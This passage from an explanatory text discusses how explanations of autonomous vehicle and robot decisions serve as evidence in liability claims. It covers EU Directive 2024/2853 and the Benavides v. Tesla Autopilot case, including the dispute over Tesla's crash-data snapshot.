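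Unlike in a real crash, the cause of a staged accident is known in advance. The organisers can give one team the full trace and another only sensor readings and video, then measure how often each team finds the cause and how long it takes. They can also plant two faults, or a misleading remark from a witness. The framework provides no such success rates, and volunteers who know that nobody was hurt will not behave quite like frightened relatives or a company facing a lawsuit. But such an experiment could measure how much a recorded reason improves an investigation, which the road cases can't do because each happened only once, with one set of records.

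## Explanations as evidence in court

Safety investigators can list every factor that contributed to a crash and recommend a change to each one. A court has to decide whether a particular person or company must pay for the harm, even when the evidence is poor. It therefore needs explanations of somewhat different facts, and a rule about which side loses if nobody can explain what the machine did.

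### What a claimant has to prove

Buiten and colleagues examine tort claims, which are civil claims seeking compensation for wrongful harm. A claimant must show that the product was defective if suing the manufacturer, or that the user was at fault, for example by not watching the road, if suing the user. The claimant must also prove the harm and show that the defect or fault caused it. The examples in the table are invented.

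| What the claimant must show | Explanation that helps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | Which part failed, or which conditions the designers had not prepared the system for | The network often missed people carrying large bags, and few appeared in its training images |
| Fault | When the user could rely on the system, what it told them and whether they could override it | The car asked the driver to take over 10 seconds before the crash, and the driver was watching a film |
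| Harm | Usually none from the machine | Hospital records and lost wages |
| Causation | How the defect or fault led to the harm | In a rerun with correct detection, the car stops in time |

To decide causation, Buiten and colleagues ask whether the defect or fault materially contributed to the harm. An investigator can often test this with the reruns described earlier. Buiten and colleagues doubt that current counterfactual methods separate causes from correlations well enough for courts to rely on them.

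Some claims can succeed without an explanation of the machine's decision. In several countries, the user of a motor vehicle is liable for the harm it causes even when the user is not at fault, so an injured pedestrian has to prove only harm and causation. The user's insurer may still want the explanation to recover what it paid from the manufacturer.

### What the system told its user

Courts may also ask what explanations the user received before and during the journey. Buiten and colleagues call these "second-order explanations". They help a court judge whether the user could reasonably have been expected to step in. In the Tempe crash, for example, the software alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to act.

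If a manufacturer sells a car as able to drive itself, a court may expect more of the car and less of its driver. The court may also want to see what the manufacturer told the regulators who approved the car.

A recorder can store the exact wording and time of each message, and whether the car displayed or spoke it. The record proves that the car gave the message, but the driver may have missed or misunderstood it.

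### "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know"

Buiten and colleagues argue that manufacturers should not be able to use this sentence as a defence. They want manufacturers to explain what they did to make their systems more predictable.

The argument is strong when the manufacturer could easily have known the answer. Decision records take up little space, so if a manufacturer doesn't know what its car detected or which rule the car applied, that is because it chose not to record this information.

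The argument is weaker when the question is why a network gave a pedestrian a score of 0.45. Engineers may narrow down the answer without finding it, so a manufacturer that says it doesn't know may be telling the truth. It can still produce its test results for similar scenes, its reasons for setting the threshold at 0.5, and the instructions the car follows when a score is low. A court can judge the design from these. Buiten and colleagues accept that courts may sometimes assign liability without a detailed understanding of what happened.

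Rejecting the defence should not mean that the manufacturer loses every unexplained case, since no software could have prevented some crashes.

Buiten and colleagues also suggest that a claim of defect could be stronger if the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a more explainable design. This is less convincing, because a lack of explanation seldom causes an injury, and a car with more readable plans could still crash more often. The main exception is information the user needed to act, such as a clear request to take over. Otherwise, explainability is better handled through the rules of evidence, by making it harder for a manufacturer to win if it can't or won't explain an accident.

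### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) takes this approach. It replaces rules from 1985, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected by one day in May 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products, so they will govern many crashes for years. A large software update may bring an older car under the new rules, because the directive's introductory recitals treat a substantially modified product as newly supplied.

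Liability under the directive does not depend on fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive explicitly counts software as a product, and its recitals treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Someone injured by a robot can therefore sue both the company that built it and the company that supplied defective perception software for it. A company that builds free open-source software into its robot is liable for defects in that software, but volunteers who wrote it outside any business are not.

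Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist, who has a video of the accident but no access to the robot's records. Under Articles 9 and 10, the case could proceed as follows:

1. The cyclist presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
3. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
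4. The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the accident.
5. If the robot was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
6. If proof is still excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, causation or both, provided that the cyclist shows that what the court is to presume is likely.

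The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. For example, it might show that the cyclist swerved into the robot's path too late for any robot to stop.

The court can also order the manufacturer to present its evidence in an easily understandable form. According to the recitals, the manufacturer may have to compile existing data into new documents. The cyclist could ask for a readable timeline of what the robot detected and chose, instead of gigabytes of coded records.

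The last presumption is the most important for neural networks. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and claimants can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how an AI system works. But they still need some evidence that a defect is likely. A video of a robot driving into a clearly visible cyclist may be enough. If a child ran out from behind a van, the video may not show whether a good system could have stopped, and the claimant may lose.

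Not knowing about a defect protects a manufacturer from liability only if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove even this exemption in some circumstances. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

No court has yet applied these rules to an accident, because they don't cover products already on the market. They also leave out damage to property used only for work, so a warehouse owner could not use them to claim for shelves that a robot knocked over.

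A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. Buiten and colleagues cite it as a proposal, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025, so claims against a careless user still depend on national law.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them, such as rejecting a job application. It seldom applies to vehicles or robots, because it covers only listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and choosing when to brake or turn is not normally one of them.

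### *Benavides v. Tesla* and the missing crash data

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour (100 kilometres an hour). It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

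Autopilot required a driver to supervise it, so the car was not fully autonomous. But the case shows how much a legal claim can depend on the records of a car that acts on sensor data.

The car had created a "collision snapshot", a set of data that included what its cameras had detected. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that immediately after the crash the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers, received confirmation and marked its own copy for deletion. An Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the server copy later, but Tesla eventually told the court that the data had been on its servers all along.

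About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data for him and said it was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew this account after finding evidence that contradicted it.

The claimants tried for years to get the snapshot from Tesla. In 2024, they recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The hacker objected because starting it could trigger a software update and destroy evidence. The two sides agreed he could work from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the stored data. He found key data marked for deletion within minutes, along with a record that Tesla had received the snapshot.

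### What the snapshot showed

The hacker used the data to make an annotated video, which the claimants played for the jury. The car detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 metres) ahead. The car's planned path went straight through the SUV.

The car was travelling at 62 miles an hour when it detected the SUV 1.9 seconds ahead. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 48 metres to stop, so immediate full braking could just have prevented the collision. Braking only after it detected the pedestrian could not have prevented the collision, but would have cut the impact speed to about 32 miles an hour.

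Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The claimants' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. The detection distances support Tesla's argument less than they seem to, because a driver who looked up at 170 feet and took a second to react would have had only about 80 feet left to brake. But an attentive driver would probably have seen the stop sign, or the signs and reflectors at the end of the road, well before that. Investigators need other evidence to work out how much time a driver had, because the snapshot shows only how much time the software had.

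In its August 2025 motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) gave two reasons why the car did not brake. Its automatic emergency braking covered only collisions with the rear of something in the car's own lane, and McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking. These may be entirely accurate explanations of the car's behaviour, but the jury had to decide whether a car designed this way was defective.

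| Claimants' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|
| Autopilot should not have worked on that road | The claimants' experts could not name a 2019 car with all the features they wanted |
| The car checked for hands on the wheel, when a camera could have watched the driver | McGee had his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds and was driving, and nobody could show that a camera would have changed his behaviour |
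| Emergency braking should have covered hazards outside the lane | This limit followed NHTSA's recommendations, and none of the leading 2019 cars in Tesla's tests could have avoided the crash |
| Tesla's warnings were inadequate | McGee had not read the manual, and the car gave him one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds |

Tesla's answers come from the party that lost the case, and the tests of other cars were its own. They are good evidence that its emergency braking was normal for 2019, but weaker evidence that a safer design was impossible, since the car had detected both the SUV and a pedestrian. The record of McGee's hands also helps both sides, because it shows that he was steering and that the monitoring system could accept a driver who was looking for his phone.

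The warnings are what Buiten and colleagues meant by second-order explanations. According to Tesla, one warning was that the cruise control would not brake while McGee pressed the accelerator, and he admitted knowing that he was responsible for controlling the car. But he still overestimated the car. Fast Company reports that he said, "I trusted the technology too much," and that he had expected the car to warn him and brake for anything it detected ahead.

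### The verdict and the appeal

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the jury did not blame Tesla; the driver had been drinking before the crash. In the Key Largo case, the people hit were bystanders, and Judge Beth Bloom let the claimants' main arguments about defects go to a jury.

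In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages.

The missing data may have affected this result. Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the snapshot intentionally, but ordered it to pay the claimants' costs of retrieving the data. Tesla complains that she let the claimants' lawyers argue that its handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt". It cites a press comment by one of the claimants' experts, who thought that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. This is only the expert's opinion, but the dispute plausibly damaged Tesla's credibility.

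Bloom rejected Tesla's motion in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber argues that the law should not force car makers to adopt features that are not industry standard. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general also filed a brief for Tesla, joined by the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which on the figures above would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

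A European court applying the new directive would treat a similar crash differently. If Tesla failed to hand over the snapshot after a court order, the court would presume a defect unless Tesla rebutted the presumption. Under the directive's recitals, a lapse of concentration is foreseeable misuse, and warnings can't make a defective product safe. If the court found that a defect had helped cause the crash, McGee's carelessness would not reduce what Tesla owed the victims. The jury's figures imply total losses of about $129 million, of which Tesla's 33 percent came to $42.6 million. Under the directive, the victims could claim all their recoverable losses from Tesla, although national law would determine the amounts.

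### Trade secrets and the only working copy

The claimants in Florida succeeded partly because the police had kept the car's computers for five years and a hacker could read them. Few claimants will have both advantages. Fortune (2018) reported that even federal investigators needed Tesla's help to read the data from a fatal crash in California, which was in a format only the company could access. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had since tightened access and that he could no longer extract the data from a similar crash.

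Manufacturers have legitimate reasons to keep code and weights secret, because a competitor could copy a network's weights and an attacker could search the source code for weaknesses. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold a trace, because a list of what the car detected, inferred and chose in its last 20 seconds reveals little about how to build the software. Under the EU directive, courts can protect secrets by limiting who sees a document or attends a hearing, or by allowing only redacted copies.

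Replay is harder to arrange, because the manufacturer usually has the only working copy of the software. The manufacturer could replay the crash many times and show the court only the favourable results. A court-appointed expert could prevent this without seeing the code. The manufacturer would first have to show that the software was the version running during the crash and that it reproduced the original log. The expert would then choose the changes to test, such as correct detection or a lower speed, and receive the results of every run.

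It is uncertain whether a claimant could demand such tests under the directive. The directive covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and its recitals extend this to documents compiled from existing data. A new simulation arguably creates new evidence. If national law did not allow the court to order one, the claimant would have to rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases.

A manufacturer can also respond to a disclosure order with documents that are of little use. In another wrongful-death case in Florida, a judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two orders to hand over evidence, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Electrek reports that Tesla produced about 123,000 pages four days before the sanctions hearing, and that the judge called them "virtually useless". A European court could order a clearer presentation, but it would need enough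 technical help to notice what was missing.

Disclosure rules also can't produce data that the machine never stored. The EU's recitals allow a presumption of defect if a product lacks a legally required recorder, but a manufacturer can meet the recorder rules described earlier without storing how its car interpreted the sensor data. It might even prefer not to store this, since a detailed trace can prove a defect. The presumption for difficult cases reduces that advantage, because a manufacturer without a trace may have little evidence to rebut the presumption.
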